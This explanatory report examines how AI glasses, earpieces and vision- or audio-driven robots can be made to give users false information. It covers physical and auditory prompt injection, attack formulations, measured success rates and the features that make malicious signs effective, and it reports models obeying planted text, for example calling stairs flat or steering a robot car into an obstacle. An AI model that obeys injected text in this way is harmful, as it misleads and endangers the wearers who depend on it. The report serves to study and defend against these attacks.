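# Manipulation of AI glasses, earpieces and other embodied assistants to deliver false information

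## How AI glasses and earpieces work, and where false information can enter

AI glasses have a camera, microphones, speakers and sometimes a small display, connected to an AI system, called the assistant, that interprets the sensor data and answers questions about what the wearer sees and hears. Earpieces, pendants, mixed-reality headsets, talking toys and some robots work on the same principle. People use them to read foreign signs, identify objects, find their way and get quick advice. The wearer acts on presented information, which is everything the device shows or says, including warnings, labels and translations. Presented information can be false because the assistant made a mistake or because somebody set out to deceive the wearer. False or misleading information intended to deceive is disinformation.

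*AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google and Vuzix tried from 2010 to 2015 to fit most of a smartphone into a pair of glasses, and failed to find a wide market. Makers then sold simpler glasses that took pictures, showed a screen or played sound. Since 2023 they have connected this hardware to large AI models, particularly vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text.

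### The devices on sale in late 2026

Most AI glasses have no display. The wearer asks a question aloud and hears the answer from speakers in the frame. The best-known example is Ray-Ban Meta. Meta introduced the third generation in September 2026, alongside a pair of audio-only glasses (Schoon, 2026, *Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs*). Google opened pre-orders on 12 November for glasses that use its Gemini models. Samsung engineered the glasses, which have a 12-megapixel camera (Izadi, 2026, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*).

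Sales of AI glasses are growing fast from a small base, and Meta dominates the market. The research firm Counterpoint found that shipments in the first half of 2026 were up 263% on a year earlier and that 96% were models without displays (Tang, 2026, *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*). Meta had 94% of that segment (Horne, 2026, *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*). Omdia, another research firm, counted 4.2 million AI glasses shipped in the same six months (Telecompaper, *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1*). In March, Omdia had forecast that the year's total would pass 15 million (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market*). That forecast now looks optimistic, since sales of Ray-Ban Meta slowed in the third quarter (KSL, *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*).

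Glasses with a display put text or pictures in front of one or both eyes. Meta Ray-Ban Display has a screen for one eye, and Meta planned to bring it to five new markets in the autumn of 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Meta Ray-Ban Display getting feature updates including holographic avatar support*). Of twelve representative products that Yuan and colleagues compare, six have a display, but only three list spatial awareness, the ability to measure where things are in three dimensions. A device without it can show a caption but will struggle to keep a label fixed to a particular object. In China, glasses with a built-in display took 34% of consumer sales in the third quarter of 2026, against 22% for AI glasses without one, in a market of 240,000 devices that also includes other kinds of viewer (figures from the research firm CINNO, reported in 观点网, 2026, *CINNO·XResearch：三季度国内消费级AI/AR设备销量24.0万台 同比增长10%*).

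Mixed-reality headsets such as the Meta Quest 3 are bulkier and place virtual objects in the wearer's view of the physical world. Virtual content drawn on or over a physical object is called an overlay, and it can hide what is beneath it. Sales of headsets are falling. Combined shipments of headsets and display glasses fell 38.7% to 1.9 million in the first half of 2026, according to Omdia figures reported in MacTech's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in the first half of 2026* (2026).

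Earbuds far outsell everything above, at more than 340 million units a year, according to a figure cited in *VueBuds* (Kim, Moudgalya and colleagues, 2026). Many already give access to a voice assistant, but they have no cameras. Kim and colleagues built a prototype by fitting a tiny black-and-white camera to each of a pair of Sony earbuds. In an online study with 74 people, the prototype's answers to visual questions earned about the same average rating as those of Ray-Ban Meta (3.33 against 3.32). No company had released earbuds with cameras when the paper appeared in April 2026.

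Pendants and pins hold a microphone, and sometimes a camera, on the user's chest. Talking toys and household robots use much the same parts but aren't worn. Toys pose an added problem because the listener may be a small child, and a robot may act on false information as well as repeat it.

### One question, from microphone to answer

Suppose a wearer picks up a packet of biscuits in a foreign supermarket and asks, "Is this safe for someone with a nut allergy?"

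In some AI glasses, including Xiaomi AI Glasses and RayNeo V4, a low-power chip monitors the microphones for a wake phrase while the main processor sleeps. When the wearer says the phrase, the glasses record the question and photograph the scene. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* that Google's glasses point their microphones at the wearer's voice by default, and that Google designed them to blank out bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the picture.

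The photograph and the question then go to a phone, and usually from there to a data centre. In *Seeing the Evidence*, Panta, Alsmadi and Baggili describe this arrangement for Ray-Ban Meta, where the glasses handle capture, a phone app handles synchronisation, and Meta's cloud service does the AI processing. Yuan and colleagues explain that the processing happens elsewhere because large models need more computing power than a chip in a pair of glasses can supply. The camera earbuds instead send their pictures over Bluetooth to a nearby computer that runs the model itself, and the answer arrives in under three seconds.

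Along the way, software turns the speech into text and often adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the wearer does not normally see. These instructions come from the operator, the company or state body that runs the assistant. The model receives them along with the wearer's question and the photograph. Some assistants also look things up, for instance by searching the web for the biscuit brand or consulting stored notes about the wearer. The model writes an answer, perhaps "Yes, I don't see any nuts in the ingredients", and the text goes back to the glasses, which speak or display it.

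A wearer who asks about a packet of biscuits in a supermarket gets a one-sentence answer. A web page about the biscuits would have an address, a date and probably the full ingredient list. It would appear among rival search results and stay on the screen while the reader thought about it. A spoken answer has none of this and is over in two seconds. The same synthetic voice reads out a line copied from the packet, a line found on somebody's website and a guess by the model, so the wearer cannot hear the difference. Text on a display is a little better because the wearer can reread it, but there is not much room for a source. The wearer could still check the ingredient list on the packet if it is in a language they know, but a plate of food in a restaurant has no list to check.

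Checking an answer afterwards is possible but awkward. Panta and colleagues recovered both questions and answers from the phone app's storage, but only with root access (full administrative control of the phone). Meta's cloud export also contained conversation records. Google keeps camera images out of the wearer's Gemini history. This protects privacy, but a wearer who later doubts an answer can't use that history to find the image it was based on.

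### Answering on request and speaking unprompted

When the wearer asks first, as in the supermarket example, Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Evil Vizier*, call this reactive triggering. In proactive triggering, the system calls the model by itself, either at intervals or whenever a new object comes into view. They classify 17 of the existing systems they surveyed as reactive, including Meta's assistant on Ray-Ban glasses, and 7 as proactive. Their example of proactive triggering is a research prototype. Yuan and colleagues expect future glasses to become more proactive. They also note that unprompted help saves the wearer effort but can interrupt at a bad moment or act on a wrong guess about what the wearer wants.

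Zhang and colleagues point out that a reactive system often signals publicly when a question begins, so malicious software can time its interference. A proactive system calls the model more often, which gives an attacker more opportunities, but an outsider has trouble knowing when those calls happen.

An attacker can also mislead the wearer of a proactive assistant, which gives warnings without being asked, just by suppressing a true warning, without saying anything false. If the glasses normally warn about nuts, the wearer may take silence as an all-clear and eat the biscuit, whereas a wearer who had asked about nuts and heard nothing would ask again. Zhang and colleagues list an allergy warning hidden behind a virtual object among the possible harms.

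### Prompt injection

Several attacks on assistants depend on a weakness in how language models receive information. The operator's instructions, the wearer's question, the words visible in a photograph and the text of a web page all enter the model in the same stream of input. Developers train models to give some parts of the stream more authority than others, but the training is imperfect and nothing in the format enforces these differences. Prompt injection exploits this weakness: an outsider supplies text, an image or a sound, and the model treats it as an instruction instead of material to read. In physical prompt injection, the outsider places words in the surroundings, where the device's camera captures them.

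A false "nut-free" sticker over the ingredient list on a packet of biscuits would fool a careful person as well as the assistant. An injected instruction, by contrast, is aimed at the model, and a person who noticed it might see only odd small print. Checking with their own eyes therefore protects wearers less than it seems to.

### Five places where falsehood can enter

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they can access and what they want. A different threat model applies at each of five points along the path of the allergy question.

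False information can enter through **the wearer's surroundings**. Anyone who can put words, pictures or sounds where the device will pick them up can try to make it give false answers to wearers who come near, without access to the device or the company behind it. Glasses capture menus and street signs all day in ordinary use, which gives attackers many opportunities. Researchers have tested the method with printed text.

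False information can enter through the sources an assistant consults. An attacker who controls a web page, a review or a product database can plant a falsehood there for the assistant to repeat, and can do so from another continent. A single fake product page with an outdated recipe for a brand of biscuits could mislead everyone who asks about them.

An attacker with code running on the glasses, on the phone or inside an app can try to change what goes into the model or what comes out. Zhang and colleagues study a fairly weak attacker of this type, who hides code in a third-party library (ready-made code from an outside developer that an app includes). The hidden code can use the app's public functions and alter the shared virtual scene, but it cannot reach private functions or stop a legitimate question once the app has sent it, so it can only change what surrounds the question. This was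 enough for working demonstrations covering Meta Quest 3, Ray-Ban Meta, Android and Microsoft HoloLens 2. One reason is that many headset apps run on game engines, which isolate pieces of code from each other less strictly than web browsers do. An attacker who took over the whole phone could do more.

An attacker can place or alter **virtual content** in the wearer's view, for instance through a malicious app, to make the wearer misjudge what is physically there. Even if the assistant's answer is correct, a green tick displayed over a food packet, or a virtual box covering the line that lists hazelnuts, can mislead a wearer who is checking for them. This attack requires a display, which the great majority of AI glasses currently lack.

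**The operator's own design.** The operator, or an advertiser or government with influence over it, can set the instructions, sources or training so that answers serve its own interests. An assistant could steer the allergic wearer to a sponsor's brand without mentioning that the biscuits may contain traces of nuts. Researchers have already studied models that advertise. Security measures against outsiders do not prevent this, because the operator has legitimate access to every part of the system. One company ships most of the world's AI glasses, so a single decision by that company could affect most wearers at once.

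Real attacks can involve more than one of these stages. In one demonstration by Zhang and colleagues, a malicious library alters the virtual scene, the model processes the altered scene, and the wearer gets a false label. The attack starts in software, but the false information passes through two other stages before the wearer sees it.

### Error and deception

Assistants often give false information even when nobody is attacking them. When 16 people tried the camera earbuds in person, the system recognised 82.5% of objects correctly, read text correctly 94.3% of the time and translated correctly 83.8% of the time. The prototype had low-resolution cameras, and better hardware should improve these figures, but roughly one wrong translation in six is a high error rate for text such as an allergy warning. Zhang and colleagues mention a different type of mistake, in which models give instructions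 for microwaving a bowl that has a metal fork in it.

A model's error and a planted falsehood sound the same to the wearer. Errors occur where the model is weak, and a better model makes fewer of them. An attacker, however, chooses the topic, the place and sometimes the victim, and can try again after a defence appears. Higher accuracy can even help the attacker, since an assistant that reads small print well will also read small print that an attacker wrote for it.

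Ordinary errors and attacks are not always easy to separate. Someone who arranges objects on a kitchen counter to create a hazard that a model is known to overlook is carrying out an attack that relies on an ordinary error. The distinction is even harder to draw when the operator may be responsible. An assistant that omits "may contain traces of nuts" could have misread the packet, or it could be following the operator's instruction to keep answers short and avoid displeasing sponsors, and a wearer who hears only the answer cannot tell which.

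## Printed signs and screens that give the assistant instructions

The simplest way to deceive someone wearing AI glasses is to put text where the camera will photograph it. The attacker needs only a printer or a screen. The text may be false, like the "nut-free" sticker, or it may tell the assistant what to answer, which is called physical prompt injection.

### Why a model can follow words in a scene

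A vision encoder divides each photograph into small patches and converts them into lists of numbers called visual tokens. The language part of the model then processes these tokens together with the wearer's question. Many vision-language models take their encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

CLIP gives a lot of weight to writing in an image. In an early experiment described in *Not What You Asked For* (2026), researchers stuck a handwritten label on an object, and CLIP classified the object as whatever was written on the label. In a later benchmark of 99 vision-language models, misleading text in photographs reduced accuracy by 26% on average. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) attributes the error to a bias in the encoder, whose representation of the picture shifts towards the meaning of irrelevant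 text and away from what the picture shows.

For a sign to act as an instruction rather than just a false label, its words must also influence the language part of the model, which developers have trained to follow written instructions. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) traces how this happens in five models and finds that text read from a picture starts to affect the output within a certain band of layers, which differs between designs. From that point on, a stranger's sign can influence the answer in the same way as the wearer's question.

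Models vary in how readily they follow such text. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) gave four models 1,000 harmful requests, first as typed text and then as pictures of the same text. GPT-4o complied with 36% of the typed requests but at most 8% of the pictures, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 47% of the typed requests and 22% of the pictures. The format made much less difference for Mistral-Large-3 and a small Qwen model. Legibility mattered for all four. Letters 6 pixels high had little effect on most of the models, and compliance levelled off at around 10 to 12 pixels.

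Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Repeat-After-Me* that models follow typed instructions more readily than instructions in pictures because developers may give them less practice with the latter. A model can therefore read a sign well and still treat it as material to describe. If so, the protection is a side effect of training and could shrink as models get better at handling images.

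### An attacker who does not know the question

Consider a blind pedestrian who stands at the top of a staircase and asks the glasses whether the way ahead is flat. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, write this kind of exchange as

y = f(q, x)

where q is the question, x is the photograph, f is the model and y is the answer. With nothing planted in the scene, a good model answers that there are stairs going down.

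Suppose somebody has fixed a notice to the wall beside the stairs. Li and colleagues describe the notice as a pair, π = (t, φ), where t is the wording and φ is its appearance, including position, size and angle. The camera captures an altered scene, x′ = g(x; π), and the pedestrian hears the answer f(q, x′). The question, the model and the staircase are unchanged, and the attack has worked if the answer is now "Yes, it's flat".

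The attacker has to print the notice before the pedestrian arrives, and so cannot know q. But people at the top of a staircase tend to ask similar things, such as whether the path is clear or whether there is a step. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker knows only the type of scene, s, and can guess the range of likely questions, Q<sub>s</sub>. The attacker's best notice is

π* = arg max<sub>π</sub> E<sub>q∼Q<sub>s</sub></sub> [ A( f(q, g(x; π)) ) ]

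Here A is 1 if the answer serves the attacker and 0 otherwise, so the expectation E is the share of likely questions for which the notice works. A notice that produces the false answer for eight of ten equally likely questions scores 0.8.

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) study a similar attacker, who knows little more than the system's public name and can't test signs on the device. They point out that earlier attacks were unrealistic because the attacker had to know the user's exact question, and people usually speak to augmented-reality devices in private. Their example is someone in a shopping mall who asks the way to a restaurant.

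### How Li and colleagues tested the attack

Li and colleagues chose six situations in which a wearer might rely on AI glasses:

- **Refusal:** an office worker wants a summary of a slide, and the planted text makes the assistant output something else.
- **Navigation:** a visually impaired wearer asks for the exit and gets the opposite direction.
- **Safety:** a wearer asks about the path ahead, and the assistant denies that there are stairs.
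- **Toxic content:** a wearer asks about a textbook, and the answer contains an offensive word.
- **Personal bias:** the assistant describes a person in the scene unfairly.
- **Event framing:** the assistant gives a hostile account of a poster or public notice.

The navigation and safety cases are plain disinformation. The bias and framing cases give slanted information, which is harder for a wearer to recognise as false. A refusal withholds information instead of falsifying it.

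In the first round, Li and colleagues used a computer to add text to 600 images from public datasets and web searches, 100 for each situation. A language model proposed short texts that might plausibly appear in each scene, and the researchers kept those that worked best across a sample of likely questions. They then tested 12 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged the answers under fairly strict rules. For example, an answer in the navigation task counted as a success for the attacker only if it gave the wrong direction without mentioning that it came from a sign.

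For the second round, they printed the text, placed it in real indoor settings and took more than 200 photographs with a pair of Meta glasses from the wearer's point of view. They gave these to the same 12 models. The experiment therefore used the glasses' camera but did not test the assistant that Meta runs on them.

Some of the printed signs were in Chinese or German, which a wearer might not understand. Others used fluorescent ink that shows up only under ultraviolet light. Li and colleagues conclude that the models can still read such signs while people overlook them. This is plausible for foreign languages, since translation is a main use of AI glasses. However, their results tables do not separate these signs from ordinary English ones, so readers cannot tell how much concealment lowers an attack's success rate. Fluorescent ink also requires an ultraviolet lamp to be on when the wearer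 takes the picture, and other people can then see the text too.

### How often the signs worked

The table below shows the results on the photographs, averaged across the 12 models. The "after" columns are from after Li and colleagues added a filter called TaCo-Guard, explained later in this section.

| Situation | Average success before | Highest for any model before | Average success after | Highest for any model after |
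|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 34% | 100% | 4% | 15% |
| Navigation | 37% | 100% | 3% | 12% |
| Safety | 49% | 100% | 8% | 23% |
| Personal bias | 25% | 92% | 3% | 12% |
| Event framing | 12% | 31% | 2% | 15% |
| Toxic content | 7% | 35% | 0% | 0% |

The attack succeeded most often on questions where a wrong answer could cause the most physical harm. The stairs and exit questions call for a short, definite reply, so one planted sentence can supply the whole answer. Getting a model to say an offensive word is harder, probably because developers train models to avoid offensive language. They can't prevent a model from calling a staircase flat in the same way, because "flat" is the right answer for most floors.

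Averages hide large differences between models, and a buyer could not have predicted one of a model's weaknesses from another. Qwen3-VL-235B, the biggest Qwen model in the test, gave the attacker's answer every time in the refusal, navigation and safety tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 never gave the wrong exit direction, but it accepted the false claim about the stairs in 62% of cases. Contrary to what the averages might suggest, Gemini 3 Flash never accepted the claim about the stairs but described people unfairly in 92% of cases.

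Larger models were often easier to deceive than smaller ones from the same developer. At a distance of 1 metre, the signs succeeded 7% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 26% of the time against the 72-billion-parameter version. They succeeded 12% of the time against GPT-4o mini and 26% of the time against GPT-4o. Larger models are probably more vulnerable because they read text better and follow complicated instructions more faithfully.

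#### Reading the percentages

The abstract of *Devil in the Lens* gives maximum success rates of 96% in simulated settings and 60% in real ones, yet the detailed results for real photographs include five scores of 100%. Each of these scores is for one model on one task, using only well-lit photographs taken within 2 metres. Li and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at 60%, but it is close to the rates for Qwen3-VL-235B when all six tasks are combined.

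The 100% scores also seem to rest on few photographs. Nearly all the scores in that set are multiples of 1/26, which implies about 26 photographs for each task. A single failure would have lowered the result to 96%. For 26 successes out of 26, the usual 95% confidence interval extends down to about 87%. Photographs of the same sign in the same few places also give less information than 26 independent trials would.

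The results tables don't include photographs without a planted sign. Some models overlook stairs even when there is no sign, so part of the attack's measured success may be ordinary error.

#### Distance, light and angle

Distance affected the signs' success more than any other physical condition that Li and colleagues varied. The signs worked against Qwen3-VL-235B 67% of the time at 1 metre, 62% at 1.5 metres, 50% at 2 metres and 29% at 2.5 metres. Over the same range, their success rate against GPT-4o fell from 26% to zero, and the average for all 12 models fell from 27% to 13%. Dim light and a 45-degree viewing angle usually made less difference. Dim light, for example, reduced the success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B from 55% to 48%.

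A letter's height in a photograph is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera, so at 2.5 metres it is 40% as tall as at 1 metre and covers 16% of the area. At a great enough distance, the model cannot read it. A poster 2.5 times as tall and wide would look the same from 2.5 metres as the original did from 1 metre, so the result shows the range of a small notice but does not establish a safe distance.

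Ling and colleagues found the same pattern with a camera on a small ground vehicle. Their signs succeeded against GPT-4o 93% of the time at 1 metre, 70% at 4 metres and 36% at 5 metres. At night they still worked 55% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. Success fell sharply at a viewing angle of 60 degrees, to 12% for GPT-4o.

At 1 metre, Ling and colleagues measured a 93% success rate against GPT-4o, while Li and colleagues measured 26%. Much of the difference probably comes from how they defined success. Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's response contained the attacker's chosen word, which could be as simple as "stop" because the vehicle had to choose from a menu of six commands. Li and colleagues required a misleading answer to a wearer's question, so their lower figure is the better guide for AI glasses.

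#### The pedestrian approaches the stairs

These results can be applied to the blind pedestrian. From several metres away, the camera captures the staircase, but the notice is illegible, so the assistant correctly warns of the stairs. When the pedestrian walks closer and asks again, the notice is legible and the assistant answers that the way is flat. The answer given closest to the edge is therefore the most likely to be false, but the pedestrian may reasonably trust it more than the first because a nearer view is normally better.

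A sighted wearer would see the stairs and ignore the glasses. The blind pedestrian could detect the stairs with a cane or a guide dog, and people who use these aids have good reason to keep relying on them. But someone who asked the glasses because they could not see would not see the notice either, so they have no way of knowing that a stranger's words influenced the answer.

### The test on Ray-Ban Meta glasses

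*Evil Vizier*, a study by Zhang and colleagues, deals mostly with malicious software, but one experiment tested a commercial product, the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from end to end. The researchers left the glasses unmodified and changed only what was in the camera's view.

In the first demonstration, Zhang and colleagues put a sticker on a packet of biscuits and asked the glasses how many calories the packet contained. The glasses reported about 170 calories without the sticker and about 200 with it, and the researchers classify the second answer as false nutritional information. The two answers also named different brands, so the 30-calorie difference does not measure how wrong the second answer was.

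In the second demonstration, a wearer asked the glasses to describe a screen showing planted text. The assistant said it could not describe the screen, then announced a fake 10% discount at Sephora, a chain of cosmetics shops. A wearer might well assume that the offer came from Meta or a paying advertiser. The same picture also triggered the announcement in a Meta Quest 3 headset app that used GPT-4o, so the weakness was not limited to Meta's model.

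These single demonstrations show that the attack could work on consumer glasses with all of Meta's own processing in place, but Zhang and colleagues give no success rate.

Zhang and colleagues also showed the glasses two scenes with hazards that nobody had planted. The assistant did not mention a mobile phone lying in a pile of dishes when asked how to clean them. It also overlooked a metal spoon when asked how long to microwave a bowl, and suggested one to two minutes. These are ordinary errors rather than attacks, so a filter for suspicious text would not prevent them.

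### Which of these models are still in use

Meta has since begun replacing the model in its glasses, so the sticker and the screen may no longer work as they did in the 2025 test, when the Ray-Ban assistant relied on the Llama family. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a gradual move to a new model, Muse Spark, starting in May 2026 on Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses in the United States and Canada. UploadVR's *Meta Muse Spark AI Model Replaces Llama On Smart Glasses* identifies the replaced model as Llama 4. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers prompt injection tests on Muse Spark as an autonomous agent, which is a different situation from a wearer asking about a packet of biscuits.

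*Devil in the Lens* also uses outdated models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL. Their developers have all released newer ones. Ling and colleagues used even older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.

Newer models resist crude attempts better, according to experiments by Chen and colleagues with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Earlier methods of writing instructions into a digital image succeeded at most 18% of the time against these models. Success rose to at least 47% when the attacker could revise each attempt after seeing the model's response. These attacks were also harder than getting a false answer about stairs, because the model had to reveal private data or issue an exact command to other software. The percentages do not apply to signs photographed by glasses, since the experiments sent digital images to software agents.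 They do suggest that attacking newer models takes more work but is still possible.

### Signs aimed at robots, drones and vehicles

When an assistant controls a machine, the machine can act on false information before anyone hears it. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studies signs that change the decisions of drones and vehicles run by vision-language models. The models used were GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller model that can run on a robot's own hardware.

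Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who knows more than the one in *Devil in the Lens*. A drone has a fixed task and fixed instructions, and their attacker has learned both and can query the model in advance. They searched automatically for the wording and colours that worked best over a set of images, then tested the resulting signs on images not used in the search. They also recorded how often the model made the attacker's preferred choice without a sign.

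| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing (simulated images) | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone searching for a police car (simulated images) | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving decisions (street photographs) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
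| Real robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The sign made GPT-4o 80 percentage points more likely to make the attacker's preferred driving decision, and InternVL only 18 points more likely. InternVL appears to be the safer model, but it already made that decision in a third of cases without a sign.

For the last two rows, Burbano and colleagues printed the signs and tested them on a small robot car. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* describes the car driving through the halls of a university building. A second vehicle blocked the way, so the correct decision was to stop, but with the sign in view, GPT-4o usually decided to go on. In one case, its written explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision but cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

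In another test, a simulated drone flew towards two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it landed on the clear roof every time. When the researchers attached a sign to the debris-covered roof labelling it safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs, even though its height, its angle and the light varied.

The choice of words mattered more than their appearance. In the landing task, well-chosen words in plain black and white worked on GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, and better colours raised this to 72.8%. Poorly chosen words worked only 6.3% of the time, even after the researchers had optimised their appearance. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also changed driving decisions, though Burbano and colleagues give no success rates for these examples. A sign tailored to one exact camera view worked 84% of the time in that view but only 48% on new images,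 while the general-purpose sign stayed at 71%. A general-purpose sign would therefore work better for deceiving people who walk past from different directions.

Many of these signs made false statements in places where true ones might appear, such as a notice that a roof is safe or the name of a police force on an ordinary car. They did not order the model to do anything, so any defence that looks for commands could miss them.

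### Blurring suspicious text

The obvious defence is to tell the model to ignore all text in the picture. That would make AI glasses useless for menus, medicine labels and street signs. Li and colleagues instead built TaCo-Guard, a filter that tries to remove only the dangerous text before the model sees the photograph. It works as follows:

1. Text-recognition software (EasyOCR) finds each piece of writing in the photograph and reads it.
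2. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gives each piece a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to act as a malicious instruction.
3. The filter blurs every piece that scores above 0.7 and leaves everything else as it was.
4. The assistant's model receives the blurred photograph with the wearer's original question.

In the pedestrian's case, the filter would blur the notice beside the stairs and leave the stairs visible, so the notice would no longer lead the model to call them flat. The filter requires no changes to the main model, so a company could add it to an existing product.

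Across all combinations of model and task, the filter reduced the average attack success rate from 27% to 3%. Against Qwen3-VL-235B in the stairs task, the rate fell from 100% to 15%, or from 26 photographs to 4 if the sample size inferred above is right. With the filter, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most vulnerable model on stairs, at 23%, down from 62%. The filter barely helped in a few cases. For example, the smallest Qwen model still gave a slanted account of events in 15% of photographs, down from 19%.

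This is a large improvement for a simple method, but a filter can also remove text that the wearer needs. "Keep out" and "Use other stairs" are instructions from strangers, and a wearer may depend on them. If the filter blurred a genuine warning, the wearer would not hear about it. Li and colleagues expect little damage to normal use because the filter blurs selectively, but they acknowledge that excessive blurring could remove useful information. They do not report how often this happens in their results section.

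The opposite error, letting false text through, is just as likely. The second step scores how much text reads like an instruction, so a false statement in the style of an ordinary sign may pass. Neither the sticker claiming that biscuits are nut-free nor a sign of the kind that diverted the simulated drone contains an instruction. An attacker may also be able to influence the score, because the scoring model is itself a language model reading the attacker's words.

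### Correcting the model from inside

Li and colleagues also tried a defence inside the vision encoder, which they call Token-Drift Gated Feature Pullback. It converts the original photograph and the version blurred by TaCo-Guard into visual tokens, then compares the two sets token by token. An unusually large difference is probably caused by the planted text, so the defence moves the original token part of the way towards its blurred counterpart. In principle this preserves more of the scene than blurring does, because it weakens the suspicious signal without erasing it.

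The evidence for this defence is thin. Li and colleagues tested it on two models and one task, navigation. The attack success rate fell from 35% to 8% on Llama-3.2-11B and from 4% to zero on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. TaCo-Guard alone had produced the same figures for both models, so the added steps had no measurable benefit. The detector also can't correct for a sign that TaCo-Guard leaves untouched, because the two versions of the photograph are identical there. Only a company with access to the model's internal calculations can install the defence.

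Other researchers are working on the same idea. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* identifies the parts of the encoder that concentrate on words and reduces their influence, which made several models more accurate when misleading text was present. *AVERT* (2026) describes a defence that alters a model's internal signals as it answers, without first determining whether an attack is under way. Its tests assume an attacker with full access to the undefended model, which makes them much more demanding than tests with a fixed set of printed signs.

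### Attackers who adapt

Li and colleagues tested both defences against signs they had written without the defences in mind. An attacker who knew that a product used TaCo-Guard could look for wording that scored below 0.7 or lettering that the text-recognition software missed. Li and colleagues call their defences prototypes and acknowledge that their signs were fairly conspicuous and their indoor settings fairly controlled.

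This gap matters because defences against prompt injection often fail once attackers adapt to them. *Render Before Reading* (2026) cites earlier work in which sufficiently strong adaptive attackers got past essentially all the defences tested, and warns that results from a fixed set of attacks can substantially overstate real protection. The fall from 27% to 3% is best read as the effect on attackers who do not know about the filter.

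One encouraging result against an adaptive attacker comes from *SecPO* (2026), which trains a model to resist injected instructions using only typed examples. Chen and colleagues' adaptive image attack succeeded 0% of the time on all three of its goals against a trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 77% to 100% against the untrained model and an earlier defence. The trained model still answered 95.2% of ordinary questions about documents correctly, down from 96.0% before training. Nobody has yet reported the same test with printed signs and AI glasses. The training also targets instructions, so it might not help with a sign that merely states something false.

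Another proposal is to accept instructions only from people the device can identify. Burbano and colleagues argue that this could work in a home, where a smart speaker might obey only household members, but not in a street or a disaster zone. A road worker holding up a handwritten sign has no credentials for a vehicle to check, yet ignoring the sign could cause an accident. They conclude that a machine has to judge whether an instruction makes sense given the machine's surroundings and task. The pedestrian's glasses, for example, would have to recognize the staircase in the photograph and rely on that over the notice on the wall.

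## False speech through earpieces and voice assistants

The pedestrian's glasses could compare the notice with the staircase in the same photograph. An ordinary earpiece has no camera, so its assistant can sense its surroundings only through sound, and the wearer gets only a spoken answer. That answer can be false even when nobody has taken over the earbuds through Bluetooth and the earpiece, phone and app all work as designed. A nearby sound may carry instructions, a website may supply a falsehood, or the assistant may mistranslate a sentence or store a false memory.

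### Sound that carries instructions

Older voice assistants turned speech into text for a language model. Many newer ones use audio-language models, which process sound directly. Software converts the recording into a series of numbers and places them beside any text in the model's input. This preserves tone of voice, music and background noise, but the wearer's request reaches the model in the same form as every other sound in the recording, which makes auditory prompt injection possible.

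The simplest version is a loudspeaker giving the assistant an order, which everyone nearby can hear. A more careful attacker alters a piece of music or recorded speech so that people hear only a slight echo. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested this method on 13 models. Their attacker knows the model's internal weights and can alter a recording that somebody will later play to the assistant, but does not know what that person will ask. In the notation used above for signs, the attacker looks for

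x̂* = arg min<sub>x̂</sub> { E<sub>q∼Q</sub> [ L( f(q, x̂), r ) ] + α D(x̂, x) }

x is the original recording, x̂ is the altered one, and r is the answer the attacker wants. L is small when the model's answer is close to r. The attacker averages over a set of sample questions, Q, as with the signs. D measures how different the altered recording sounds from the original, and α sets how much concealment matters. A further term, omitted here, rewards sounds that draw the model's attention away from the user's question.

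The researchers used 100 questions to prepare each 15-second sound and tested it on 100 others. The attack's average success rate ranged from 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour. One kind was disinformation, in which the sound was meant to make the model say that scientists had proved the Earth flat or that eating ice cream improves memory. Two models resisted this slightly better than the rest because they more often went on to correct the false sentence. A wearer who stopped listening after the first sentence would miss the correction.

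Chen, Wang and colleagues also attacked three commercial services from Microsoft and Mistral. The disinformation sounds succeeded 83% of the time against Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, 55% against Mistral's Voxtral Mini and 37% against its larger Voxtral Small. The researchers had practised on downloadable versions of the first two models, but for Voxtral Small they had practised only on Voxtral Mini. They sent only sounds that had already worked on their own copies, so an untested sound would succeed less often. They acknowledge that the attack transfers poorly between unrelated models.

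Every sound in these tests reached the model as a digital file, without passing through a loudspeaker, room or microphone. The researchers tested no phones, earbuds or glasses.

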